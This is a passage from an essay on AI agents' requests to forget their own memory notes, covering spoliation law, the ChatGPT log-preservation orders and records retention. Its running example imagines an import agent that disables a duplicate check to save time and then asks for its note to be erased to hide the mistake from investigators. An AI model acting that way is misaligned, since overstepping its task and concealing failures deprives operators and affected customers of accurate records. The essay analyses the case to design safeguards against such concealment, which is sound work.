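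DeChant would let an agent shape a memory while writing it, but not edit it afterwards. Read literally, this ban on editing also forbids what many agents do every day. In Managed Agents, for example, an agent can shorten, merge and delete old notes as routine upkeep. Nobody treats this as a request to forget, although the effect on the live file is the same. It would be strange to let the import agent overwrite its note without telling anyone but refuse to consider an open request to forget it. The operator at least learns from an open request which note the agent wanted removed and what reason it gave, which matters because an agent may have an incentive to conceal a mistake.

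### Ending a conversation as a precedent

The nearest thing to a forgetting request in a deployed product is Claude's ability to end a conversation that causes it "apparent distress". Anthropic announced this feature on 15 August 2025 as exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems. Goldstein and Lederman call it the first product decision made because language models might have welfare. It shows that a developer can act on that possibility without settling whether models have welfare.

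Claude's ability to end a chat does little harm to the record. A user can go back to an earlier point in the ended chat and continue from there, so the earlier exchange evidently survives. Claude makes this decision itself, which goes further than requesting forgetting, but ending a chat only stops what would have come next. A forgetting request concerns something that has already happened and that other people may need to know about, which is a good reason for someone else to decide it.

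Goldstein and Lederman object that letting Claude end chats may harm what the feature was meant to protect. They argue that if anything has welfare, it is the instance that takes part in a single conversation rather than the model. Two instances running at the same time do not share information, they can compete ruthlessly against each other in games, and with different prompts one may behave like a careful researcher and another like a political zealot. On their account, an instance lasts as long as its beliefs and desires form a continuous stream, which in practice is until the conversation ends for good. An instance that ends a chat may therefore be ending its own life without having been told so. They compare this to a company selling a gadget for escaping awkward social occasions without mentioning that it kills the user.

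They reject the reply that the user can restart the chat from an earlier point, because few people would regard being returned to their 2015 selves as surviving. They take more seriously the reply that the chat's end may be closer to dreamless sleep than to death if the developer saves the chat and someone later continues it.

Another problem with the objection is that it applies to every conversation, since they all end, usually because the user stops typing. Goldstein and Lederman accept that users might be killing something whenever they close a chat. They suggest that the total welfare of all instances may matter, rather than the survival of each. If that is right, an early exit from an abusive chat does little harm. Their complaint about consent holds either way, since Anthropic could easily tell the instance what the option does.

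They say that an instance ends with its conversation partly because the next one remembers nothing of it. An agent with a memory store carries some beliefs from one session to the next, so by their test it may persist to some degree. Withholding one note out of several thousand would hardly affect that continuity, but emptying the whole store might break it, so an operator should be much slower to grant a request to forget everything than a request to forget a single item. In both cases, the agent should learn what it will lose and whether the operator can restore it before it confirms the request.

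### The witness who wants to forget

People sometimes have good reason to want a memory dulled when others need it intact. Suppose a woman saw a stabbing and has barely slept since. A doctor offers her a drug that may weaken traumatic memories (researchers have tried propranolol, a heart drug, with mixed results), but the criminal trial, where she may have to testify, is months away. The legal scholar Adam Kolber examined this kind of conflict in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006) and argued that people have a deeply personal interest in controlling their own minds, and that memory dampening may need thoughtful regulation but does not justify broad restrictions.

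The woman's case is hard because her memory is the only record of what she saw. That memory keeps her awake, but it is also evidence, so a drug that relieves her may damage her testimony. Lawyers could record her account first, but the defence may later think of questions the recording doesn't cover, and she knows more than she would put into any statement.

An agent's note, by contrast, can be copied exactly with almost no effort, and it holds no information beyond its text. When the import agent opens its note in April, it has no more information about 1 March than an engineer who reads the same file, unless it can also access other records of that day. An investigator who has a copy therefore loses nothing when the note is withheld from the agent.

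This suggests keeping both a working memory, which the agent reads and may tidy, and a closed archive, which it can neither read nor change. The harness writes every note to both at the same time, so the archive keeps the original wording even if the agent later changes its own copy. If the operator archived a note only when a request arrived, the agent might already have rewritten it. Granting a forgetting request then means removing the note only from the working memory.

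The archive removes most of the conflict. But an agent in the middle of a session is closer to the human witness, because its context window may hold things that nobody has saved. Unless the harness keeps a complete trace, clearing that window could destroy the only copy.

An investigator may also want to ask the agent new questions. They can show the archived note to the same model and ask why an agent might have switched off the duplicate check. The model would be inferring its answer from the text rather than remembering, but the agent's answer in April would also have been an inference. But the investigator needs the same version of the model, and developers retire old versions. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, which doesn't help a customer who can't run them.

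An agent that no longer sees the import note may also lose its lesson and switch the check off again. An archive it can't read won't prevent that. The operator can replace the note with a stub, a short notice that something is missing and that the check must stay on for imports from the old database. The agent then keeps the instruction without the story behind it. Archiving preserves accountability, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the customer whose divorce is in the notes, because the archive is another copy of those notes.

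Dampening in the strict sense dulls the feeling and leaves most of the facts in place. For an agent, the equivalent would be rewriting a note in flatter language, such as replacing a customer's insults with a line recording that the customer was abusive and the agent refused a refund. Glover tried something like the reverse, storing a pattern of the small model's internal activity linked to emotion and feeding it back in later. The threat rating for the dark street was 7.33 with both the note and this pattern, 6.60 with the note alone, and 3.45 with neither. Most of the rise came from the words, which suggests that rewording could matter, although the note was not purely factual and included phrases such as "frightening and painful".

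In a separate test of decision-making, the model made good choices 80% of the time when it had both the factual note and the emotional pattern, and 52% of the time with the note alone. If something similar holds for larger models, toning down the emotion in a note might make it less useful, much as losing fear can leave a person less able to avoid real danger. An operator who has the original in the archive can try the milder version for a few weeks, compare the agent's work before and after, and restore the old wording if the work gets worse.

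## Spoliation and legal holds

An operator who keeps the original of a suppressed note is also in a better position if sued. Spoliation is the loss, alteration or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve, and a court can penalise it without knowing what the evidence would have shown. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronically stored information. The law firm McGuireWoods points out on its blog, Subject to Inquiry, that the federal rules do not distinguish between data written by people and data generated by AI systems. An agent's notes and traces can therefore be evidence, just as emails can.

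### Rule 37(e) in order

A court applying the rule first has to find four things:

1. The party had a duty to preserve the information, because a lawsuit was under way or the party could anticipate one.
2. The information is lost.
3. The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
4. Further discovery (the stage at which each side must hand over evidence) cannot restore or replace it.

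The court can impose sanctions under the rule only if all four of these are present, and the remedy then depends on harm and motive. If the loss prejudices the other party, meaning it damages that party's ability to make its case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For instance, it might bar the party that lost the data from relying on what is left of it.

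The severe remedies require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information in the litigation, and even gross negligence is not enough. The court may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, or tell the jury that it may or must do so, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The court may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

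English law has no single rule with these steps. In the business courts of England and Wales, a practice direction requires anyone who knows they may become a party to a case to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents, including suspending routine deletion. If a party has destroyed something, the judge decides what to infer from the destruction and the rest of the evidence, and can strike out a claim or defence if a fair trial is no longer possible. No rule requires intent to deprive before a judge can draw an adverse inference, although deliberate destruction makes one far more likely. An operator that destroys documents through carelessness therefore lacks the firm protection it would have under Rule 37(e) in the United States.

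### Deleted text messages in Delaware

A May 2026 ruling applied the American rule to ordinary business records. Jason Gerstman had sold some heating and air-conditioning businesses, and the buyers suspected him of helping former employees take work to a competitor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinion & Order* (2026) recounts that he deleted text messages with one of those employees in early 2024, before any litigation between him and the buyers.

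The court held that Gerstman already had a duty to keep them. In October 2023 the buyers had sent letters of demand to two of the employees and to the competitor. Gerstman received none, but he had consulted a lawyer and had written in a text that he "wouldn't put it past them to try" suing him.

The buyers spotted the gap because some threads showed a "like" on a message that was no longer there. Gerstman's side twice assured them that nothing was missing, and he admitted the deletions only in autumn 2025. His own forensic expert could not establish when he had deleted the messages or how many there were. Gerstman argued that the messages only repeated what he had already handed over, but the court did not accept this because the buyers had never had a chance to read them. It found clear and convincing evidence of bad faith, ordered an adverse inference, and awarded the buyers their legal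 fees for the dispute over the texts.

The same court refused sanctions over missing call records because the buyers had not shown that Gerstman suppressed or withheld them. ("Suppress" here means to keep evidence from an opponent, not to keep an item from a model.) Similarly, a gap in an agent's records would not prove spoliation. But if a company had erased a note, a court would be unlikely to accept the company's own description of what the note contained.

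Lawyers' chats with AI models have also come up in sanctions cases. *Miller v. Regions Bank*, which led to sanctions in 2026, involved a lawyer who had deleted a ChatGPT history. Because a person deleted it, the case doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent requests a deletion and other software carries it out.

### Applying the steps to the import note

Suppose the duplicate accounts caused a customer to be billed twice, and on 10 April the customer threatens to sue. From then on, the company has a duty to preserve its information about the failed import. The engineer cleared out old sessions in early March, before the threat, so that was probably not spoliation. That would change if staff had already been discussing a likely claim, as Gerstman had. In either case, the duty would apply to deleting the note on 20 April.

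If the operator suppresses the note but keeps an exact copy, nothing is lost, so Rule 37(e) doesn't apply, whatever the reason for the suppression. Sealing is equally safe as long as the company's lawyers can still find the note and hand it over. Erasure is a loss, and redaction is too if no complete copy survives. Some routine tidying, such as cutting the note down to its lesson, is also a loss, even if the agent never made a forgetting request.

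The committee that drafted the current rule wrote that reasonable steps need not be perfect. According to Subject to Inquiry, courts do not yet appear to have considered which steps are reasonable for AI records. In the import case, the company would probably fall clearly short of reasonable steps, because its platform may discard the only full version of the note as soon as somebody deletes the file, and the company could have exported it in minutes.

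What can replace a lost note depends on what the note was evidence of. The traces of the April imports contain the note's exact words, so they could replace its text, but a weekly summary that repeats only the lesson could not. The note is the agent's own account, so it could not replace the deleted trace of the import.

The New York Times and OpenAI disagreed over the same point. The Times and other publishers suing OpenAI say that in November 2024 its engineers erased programs and search results that the publishers' lawyers had stored on a machine OpenAI provided (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had requested the change that caused this, that no actual data was lost, and that the lawyers only had to run their searches again. If that is right, the erasure delayed the lawyers but did not destroy any evidence.

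Losing the note could prejudice the customer, who can prove the double billing without it but not that the company's agent turned off a safeguard to save time. That fact could matter a great deal to a claim of negligence. The company may also need the note, for example to show that the failure was a single event and that the company acted on the lesson.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The publishers' lawsuit has also tested what happens when software deletes possible evidence as a daily routine. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI products. The case is now one of a dozen or so before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

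The publishers want ChatGPT's output logs, the stored conversations between users and the model, because these could show how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting conversations that users had asked it to delete or had held in a temporary mode.

In January 2025 Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

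OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang's second *Order* (2025), three days later, rejected this argument because it assumed that deleted chats resembled the others. A user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, and the surviving chats would then understate the copying. Wang left open whether preserving everything was proportionate and invited both sides to suggest ways to test whether the deleted chats were different.

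This reasoning applies more strongly to agents. Any notes an agent finds unpleasant, and so asks to forget, would probably be records of failure. If an operator erased them on request, the remaining notes would make the agent look more reliable than it had been.

Judge Stein kept the preservation order in force in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The parties then negotiated an agreement to end it, which the court approved on 9 October 2025, according to the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. As of 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to set aside newly deleted logs, but it had to keep those it had already set aside. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for privacy reasons, and required continued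 preservation for selected accounts, identified by their internet domains.

### The order to produce 20 million logs

The two sides also disagreed about how many of the surviving logs the publishers could read. OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024.

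OpenAI then changed its position and wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, the National Law Review (2026) reports. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy was still at risk when a protective order already limited who could see the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

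OpenAI (2025) argued to Judge Stein that disclosure on this scale was "irreconcilable" with the requirement that discovery be proportionate. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. By the publishers' account, he considered the users' privacy interest weaker than the one in an earlier wiretap case, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business.

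OpenAI had produced the sample in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. A week after that hearing, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The ruling required the parties to agree on how to protect users' identities (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness on its data, Vincent Monaco, was not properly prepared for questioning, but put off deciding whether to impose sanctions.

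### The sanctions motion of July 2026

The publishers questioned Monaco again in April, and on 9 July they asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Their central charge is that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, although it had already done so. They also make several accusations about lost or inaccessible records:

- On at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed logs, tens of billions of them in all, which made them unsearchable.
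- It destroyed almost all logs from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.
- It destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.
- It went on deleting after the May 2025 order, and so had to replace over a million conversations already chosen for the sample of 20 million. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.

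These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony behind them. The publishers say, for instance, that OpenAI considered complying with the preservation order but took no steps to do so. In May 2025, however, Wang wrote that OpenAI had begun to take the necessary steps. By February 2026 Wang was less satisfied and spoke of "an ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

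Compressing logs is also different from deleting them. OpenAI retrieved and decompressed logs to build the sample, so compressed logs are expensive to use but not lost under Rule 37(e). A sealed archive of agent notes could draw the same complaint. An operator who can't search the archive when a lawyer asks will have to explain why, even if every note is in it.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample but still let them use it for limited purposes. They also want a finding that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of their articles, a jury instruction to that effect, and their costs. They argue that OpenAI intended to deprive them of the evidence. Rule 37(e) requires that intent for an adverse inference, and in New York the publishers need to show only that it is more likely than not, under a 2025 appeal ruling, *Hoffer v. Tellone*.

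The publishers can also seek sanctions without proving intent. Rule 37(b) allows sanctions for disobeying a court's discovery order, and they cite a New York decision that ordinary negligence is enough. If Wang agrees, a company that lets automatic deletion run after a court has ordered it to stop could face some of the same penalties as one that meant to hide evidence.

OpenAI replied in August. *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026) quotes it as calling the motion an "end run around proving their case". According to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026), OpenAI also says in the filing that the publishers have mischaracterised events and are objecting to routine practices in a heavily fought case. OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

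The sample now matters to the main question in the case. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found only 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The replaced chats alone are unlikely to have changed that count much. The publishers' itemised figures put them at about 1.7 million, though elsewhere in the motion they say over two million. For the true count to be double, word-for-word copying would have to be more than ten times as common in the replaced chats as in the rest. The chats that OpenAI deleted before anyone drew a sample are a more serious problem, because none of them could be selected and nobody can now count what they contained.

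The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's account of the lawsuit lists court filings up to October 2026 and mentions no ruling on the motion, though OpenAI has little reason to publicize a loss. Hendrix reports that in November Judge Stein was preparing to consider, without a trial, whether the training was lawful.

### The cost of keeping everything

Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI had to keep or hand over had nothing to do with the lawsuit. While the preservation order was in force, a user who deleted a chat about an illness or a marriage could not get it destroyed, whatever OpenAI had promised. After the order ended, OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside.

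Removing names helps only up to a point. The 19 billion redactions show how a company can protect users so thoroughly that the evidence becomes useless. Lighter redaction leaves more for lawyers to read, and people often describe themselves in ways that a search for names and addresses won't catch. The court also strictly limited who may see the logs, which gives users some protection that redaction can't.

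Keeping every note forever is not the safe response to this case for an operator of agents, because a large archive costs money to search, exposes people like the customer whose divorce ended up in an agent's notes, and gives any future opponent more to demand. When no dispute is expected, Rule 37(e) does not stop a company from routinely deleting old notes. When a dispute arises, the company needs to be able to stop deleting the relevant records quickly without having to keep all the others.

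### Whose intent counts when an agent asks

Suppose that on 20 April, ten days after the customer threatened to sue, the import agent asks for its note to be erased. Approval software grants the request within seconds, without any employee knowing. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so what follows is legal argument.

The company would almost certainly be held responsible for the loss itself, because it gave the software the power to delete and could have revoked it. In the ChatGPT dispute, users asked for many of the deletions and software carried them out, yet Wang's preservation order described the result as data "that OpenAI has been destroying". The order did not find OpenAI at fault, but it would be surprising if a court treated a company as less responsible for requests from its own agent than for requests from its customers. The company should therefore expect at least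 an order to cure the prejudice.

An adverse inference requires intent, which the court should look for in the people who set up the system, approved the deletion or left the software running. If a manager learned of the claim and kept automatic approval on, hoping it would delete awkward notes, the manager intended to deprive the customer of evidence. A court could infer that intent from the circumstances, much as the Delaware court considered Gerstman's later denials. If nobody at the company had thought about the deletions, the company was careless, and the severe remedies should not be available.

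The customer might argue instead that the agent's own motive counts, because an employer is generally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. The trace might include a line where the agent writes that it wants the note deleted before an investigator reads it. But a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it acted, and the law has no settled way to attribute a state of mind to software.

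Courts draw an adverse inference because people tend to destroy evidence they fear will hurt them, and that reasoning usually supports the same conclusion. If an agent wants a note deleted to conceal its own mistake, that suggests the note would have hurt the company in court, whereas wanting it gone because it slows down new imports doesn't suggest this either way. I expect a customer's lawyer to rely on the line in the trace that shows the agent wanted to conceal its mistake. A judge could reasonably let the jury hear that line as evidence of the note's contents without treating it as the company's intent.

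A company that sets up software to delete incriminating records acts with intent to deprive, so looking only at people's intent does not let companies avoid responsibility by leaving the deletions to software. If the company had no such purpose, the court can still bar it from relying on related evidence, and after a preservation order the court may not need to find intent at all.

Records about a deletion can also become evidence. In November 2025 a magistrate judge rejected a claim of legal privilege and ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about deleted training datasets (Konnath, 2025, *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL*). A company should therefore keep each forgetting request, the decision and the reason for it, and should write the reason expecting an opponent to read it.

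### A legal hold from trigger to release

A legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion of records relevant to an actual or expected legal dispute or investigation. A company normally issues one itself, before any judge is involved, to meet its duty to preserve those records.

The duty to preserve records begins when the company knows, or reasonably should know, that a dispute is coming. The usual sign is a letter of claim, though the Delaware case shows that a letter to somebody else can be enough. Subject to Inquiry warns that many AI services delete data within 30 days, so records can be deleted while lawyers are still drafting the hold notice. For the import note, the company should export the file and its version history on the day the customer's letter arrives and settle the details afterwards.

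The hold should cover material relevant to the dispute. Here that would include the note and its earlier versions, any summaries that repeat it, the traces of sessions in which the agent opened it, and the database records of the failed import. It should also include the settings that determined what the agent could read, and the forgetting request itself. The note about the other customer's divorce is irrelevant to the claim and should stay outside the hold.

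The notice goes to the custodians, the people who control the records. In this company they include the engineer who clears out old sessions and may never have thought of them as evidence. The agent should not be a custodian, because its operators can't rely on it to follow an instruction in every later session. Instead, the operators can remove its ability to change the held copies.

Somebody then has to switch off automatic deletion for the records in scope, including expiry dates and any software that grants forgetting requests by erasing notes. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. For agents, it is probably more useful to pause deletion by individual note or memory store. The agent can keep tidying its working memory as long as the archive holds an unaltered original.

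A company's duty also extends to vendor-held records that it has a legal right or practical ability to obtain, which may include notes it can export from a hosting platform. Subject to Inquiry cautions that courts might treat a company that merely licenses an AI tool differently from OpenAI, which built its own. Relying on that distinction would be unwise when the company can easily export the records. If the platform holds an encrypted summary that only the vendor can read, the company should still preserve it and ask the vendor about access.

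Once the dispute is over, including any appeal, the company should check that no other hold covers the same records and then release the hold in writing. Ordinary deletion then resumes, and the company can carry out any erasure it had postponed. A hold can also end in stages, as under the agreement in the ChatGPT case, where the company stopped collecting new records but kept the old ones.

A legal hold blocks erasure, and it blocks redaction unless a complete copy survives, but it need not block suppression. Wang's order required OpenAI to preserve and segregate the deleted chats, but not to keep them in ordinary use. The company using the import agent could therefore grant the agent's request on 20 April, in the middle of the dispute, by withholding the note and keeping the original. It should record exactly when the withholding began, because someone may later need to establish what the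 agent could read on a given day. If the dispute concerns how the agent still behaves, the company should first save a copy of the agent's current set-up, since suppressing the note may change that behaviour.

### Whether to tell the agent about the hold

Employees have to know about a legal hold because they could otherwise delete held records by accident. An agent with write access could make the same mistake, which is a reason to tell it about the hold too. But the operator can prevent accidental deletion by the agent more reliably by keeping the held originals where it has no write access.

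Telling the agent the details has drawbacks. A notice that the note about the duplicate check is evidence in a lawsuit would put much of what the agent had asked not to see back into the model's input. An agent that knows which failure the lawyers are studying could also start to phrase its notes for them, which would make its later records weaker evidence. The notice may contain confidential legal advice too, which the agent might repeat to a customer.

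It is awkward for the operator to say nothing when an agent has asked for erasure and believes the note was erased. The operator should not tell the agent that a note is gone when it is in an archive. A standing statement that suppressed notes may be kept for other readers would be true whether or not a hold exists, and would reveal nothing about a particular case. If the agent asks for erasure during a hold, the operator can say that the agent will stop seeing the note and that the company is keeping a copy.

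## Retention schedules and how long agent records are kept

A company that withholds a note from an agent but keeps a copy still has to decide when to destroy the copy. Archivists make this kind of decision with a retention schedule, which sets how long an organisation keeps each class of record and what happens to it afterwards. A legal hold overrides the schedule for the records it covers, but most records never come under one.

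### From appraisal to destruction

Archivists rarely judge documents one at a time, because a large organisation produces far too many. They group records into classes by the work that produced them, such as paying suppliers or managing user accounts. They then appraise each class by judging who will need it, for what, and for how long. ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, bases appraisal on an organisation's work, legal duties and risks. An archivist can therefore decide how long to keep a class before any of its documents exist.

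Each class of records has a retention period and an event that starts it. US federal agencies, for instance, keep the financial records of a purchase, including a purchase of AI software, for six years after the final payment. Because the period starts at the final payment, the order, invoice and receipt all expire together, whatever their dates.

When the retention period ends, the agency destroys the records or, if they have lasting value, transfers them to the National Archives. Only a few per cent of federal records end up there. The agency needs written authority for either step. To get it, the agency proposes a schedule, the public can comment, and the Archivist of the United States approves or changes it. One set of proposals, open for comment until 5 June 2026, included Bureau of Prisons records, according to PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules. The Archives issues General Records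 Schedules for types of records that many agencies have in common.

Under ISO 15489, organisations should likewise authorise and document the destruction of records. Without that documentation, nobody could later tell whether a missing record had reached the end of its retention period or somebody had quietly removed it.

### AI prompts and logs as federal records

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to agencies on 21 August 2026, states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt, answer or log becomes a record because of how the agency uses it, for example if staff rely on it for a decision or circulate it to colleagues. An agency needs an approved schedule to dispose of a record, but it can discard anything else at any time.

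This distinction matters most for logs of what people typed into an AI system and what it returned. An agency's log of all its employees' AI use is not automatically a record. In one of the Archives' examples, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, captures the log of that person's AI use and investigates. The captured log then becomes a record and belongs in the case file.

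This rule works only if somebody becomes suspicious while the log still exists. In the import case, an engineer deleted the old sessions within a week, and a federal agency in the same position could argue that it was free to delete the log because it had not yet used it for anything. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions insulate their decisions from oversight. The U.S. Army (2025) took a broader approach and told the owners of its AI systems to capture and manage the records those systems generate, including prompts and AI-generated content.

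The Archives has not yet dealt with notes that agents write for themselves. All five of the common uses it describes begin with an employee asking an AI platform for something. The Archives treats the nearest human equivalent, a rough note that an employee keeps only as a reminder, as a personal file and not a record. An agency should still treat a note like the import note as a record. Although the agent wrote it to remind itself, the note sits in a system the company controls, and later sessions relied on it when deciding how to run an import.

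Whether an agent's note counts as a record could depend on where it is stored. The Archives says that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that a third-party platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, unless someone downloads it or otherwise captures it for official use. An agency whose agent keeps its notes on a vendor's servers might conclude that the notes become records only when exported. That would discourage the agency from exporting them, even though export is the best protection against losing them.

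If the note is a record, its class decides how long it lasts. Two classes in the General Records Schedules allow quick destruction:

- A *transitory* record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy it when it is no longer needed.
- An *intermediary* record is one that somebody uses to create a later record. The agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

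The intermediary class is risky for agent notes, though it makes sense for a draft that a finished report replaces. If the harness builds a weekly summary from the import note, an agency that classed the note as intermediary could destroy it that week and lose the admission that the agent had switched the check off. Chen and colleagues found that summaries leave a lot out, so a summary should not count as a replacement for the notes behind it.

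### Who decides when a record ends

Under a retention schedule, the company destroys records according to a rule set in advance for a whole class of records. A forgetting request can change when the agent stops reading a note, but it should not change when the company destroys it. If the company keeps original notes for a year, it keeps the import note for a year, even if the agent wants it gone sooner or a manager finds it embarrassing. The company doesn't have to work out whether the agent's motive was innocent before deciding how long to keep the evidence.

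An agent could still indirectly influence when a record is destroyed. If the retention period depends on the folder a note is saved in, the agent can shorten it by filing an account of a failure under "scratch". The harness should instead assign the retention class using facts the agent does not control, such as which job was running and whether it ended in an error. The agent should not control the event that starts the retention period either. If the period ran from the day the agent stopped using a note, a request to forget the note would start it.

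People can also misuse a schedule by enforcing it only when trouble is near. In October 2001, as investigations of Enron approached, a lawyer at Enron's accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, reminded colleagues of the firm's document retention policy, and staff then shredded large quantities of paper. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, and observed that telling staff to follow a valid retention policy is not ordinarily wrongful. By then the firm had all but collapsed. A company is safer if its software deletes expired records on the same dates every month, because it then won't have to explain why it began enforcing the policy just before an investigation.

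A private company has no Archivist to approve its schedule. The team that runs the agent has an interest in short retention periods, so someone outside that team should approve them and write down the reasons.

### Records that nobody foresaw

The main objection to schedules is that their writers have to anticipate what kinds of records will exist. Before 1 March, nobody at the company would have thought to create a class for an agent's account of a shortcut it took. The National Archives has a similar problem on a larger scale, since its General Records Schedules do not yet cover agencies' policies on AI use or their AI training data.

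A federal agency cannot destroy a record that no retention schedule covers, so if the schedules fail to anticipate a type of record, the agency has to keep it. Keeping it takes up storage and may expose private information for longer than necessary, but it preserves the evidence. Most new records also fit an existing class, because classes are based on the work a record documents, not the tool used to create it. For example, an email that an employee writes with AI falls under the schedule for emails.

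Archivists can also amend a schedule. In the National Archives' *Draft General Records Schedule for Agency Review* (2026), for example, they asked agencies to comment on revised rules for email. The Archives is also considering new items for AI policies and training data. Until it adds them, agencies can propose their own schedules.

These replies do not help when an unforeseen record seems to fit an existing class. The import note looks like any other working note, so the company would file it with the rest and destroy it on schedule without noticing a gap. The company could instead reclassify records in response to later events. When a job ends in an error or a customer complains about it, the harness can move everything from that job to an incident file with a longer retention period. This works only if the ordinary period is long enough for failures to surface. Duplicate accounts may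 go unnoticed until the next round of bills, so a week would be too short.

A formally approved decision can still be unwise. A fire in 1921 badly damaged the returns of the 1890 US census. In 1932 the Census Bureau listed the surviving papers for destruction and asked the Librarian of Congress whether any had historical value. The Librarian identified none, and Congress authorised the destruction in 1933, which genealogists still regret. Historians can at least trace who approved the decision.

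### Records that exist but stay closed

Later census returns show that an archive can seal a record, keeping it without letting the public read it. The US National Archives closes individual returns, with their names, ages and households, for 72 years. It opened the 1950 returns on 1 April 2022 and will open the 1960 returns in April 2032. While the returns are closed, people can still obtain their own entries, and the Census Bureau can use the returns for statistics.

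The 72-year rule limits only who can read the returns, which the Archives keeps permanently. An agent's note likewise needs two dates, one when the agent stops reading it and one when the company destroys it. In the import case, the first could be 20 April and the second the following spring.

A census closure also has an end date, which could be useful when withholding agent records. A company might withhold the import note for six months and then review the decision, in case the agent is about to work with the old database again. Without a review date, the note could stay withheld after no one remembers why.

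A company can close an archive to an agent by keeping it in a separate store and attaching only the working store to the agent's sessions. In one example in Anthropic's guide to agent memory, a developer moves an old memory to a path that begins with "archive", but the file stays in the same store, so an agent with that store attached can still open it. Anthropic allows up to eight stores per session and suggests using several when their contents have different lifecycles. Developers cannot detach a store from a running session, so if the archive store is already attached, the agent loses access only when the next session starts without it.

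### Periods fixed by law

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for the logs of "high-risk" AI systems. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but one that copies customer records between databases is unlikely to. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). An employer that builds its own hiring agent may be both provider and deployer.

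Six months is only the minimum, because the period must also suit the system's purpose. If rejected applicants have more than six months to bring a claim, a careful employer would keep the logs longer. Other European or national law, especially on personal data, can change the period. Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control. An employer might say it doesn't control logs on a vendor's servers, but that excuse is weak if the employer's own harness handles every input and output before the vendor deletes its copy.

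The Act's definition of a log fits the trace much better than the memory store. But because traces record the notes an agent writes or opens, the employer may have to keep a copy of a note's text for six months even if the Act does not cover the note file itself.

Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after they put a system on the market or into service. An investigator in 2034 could therefore read how a hiring agent from 2028 was supposed to work, but the logs of what it did might have been deleted more than five years earlier.

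These duties do not yet apply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Rule 17a-4 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep ledgers and similar records for six years and business communications for three. A message that an AI agent sends to a customer about a trade is a business communication, so the firm must keep it for three years.

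The SEC used to accept electronic records only on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, firms have also been allowed to use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the identity of whoever made it, and lets the firm re-create the original. People or software can edit a record in such a system, provided the firm keeps the earlier versions for the full retention period. This is similar to pairing an agent's working memory with a closed archive.

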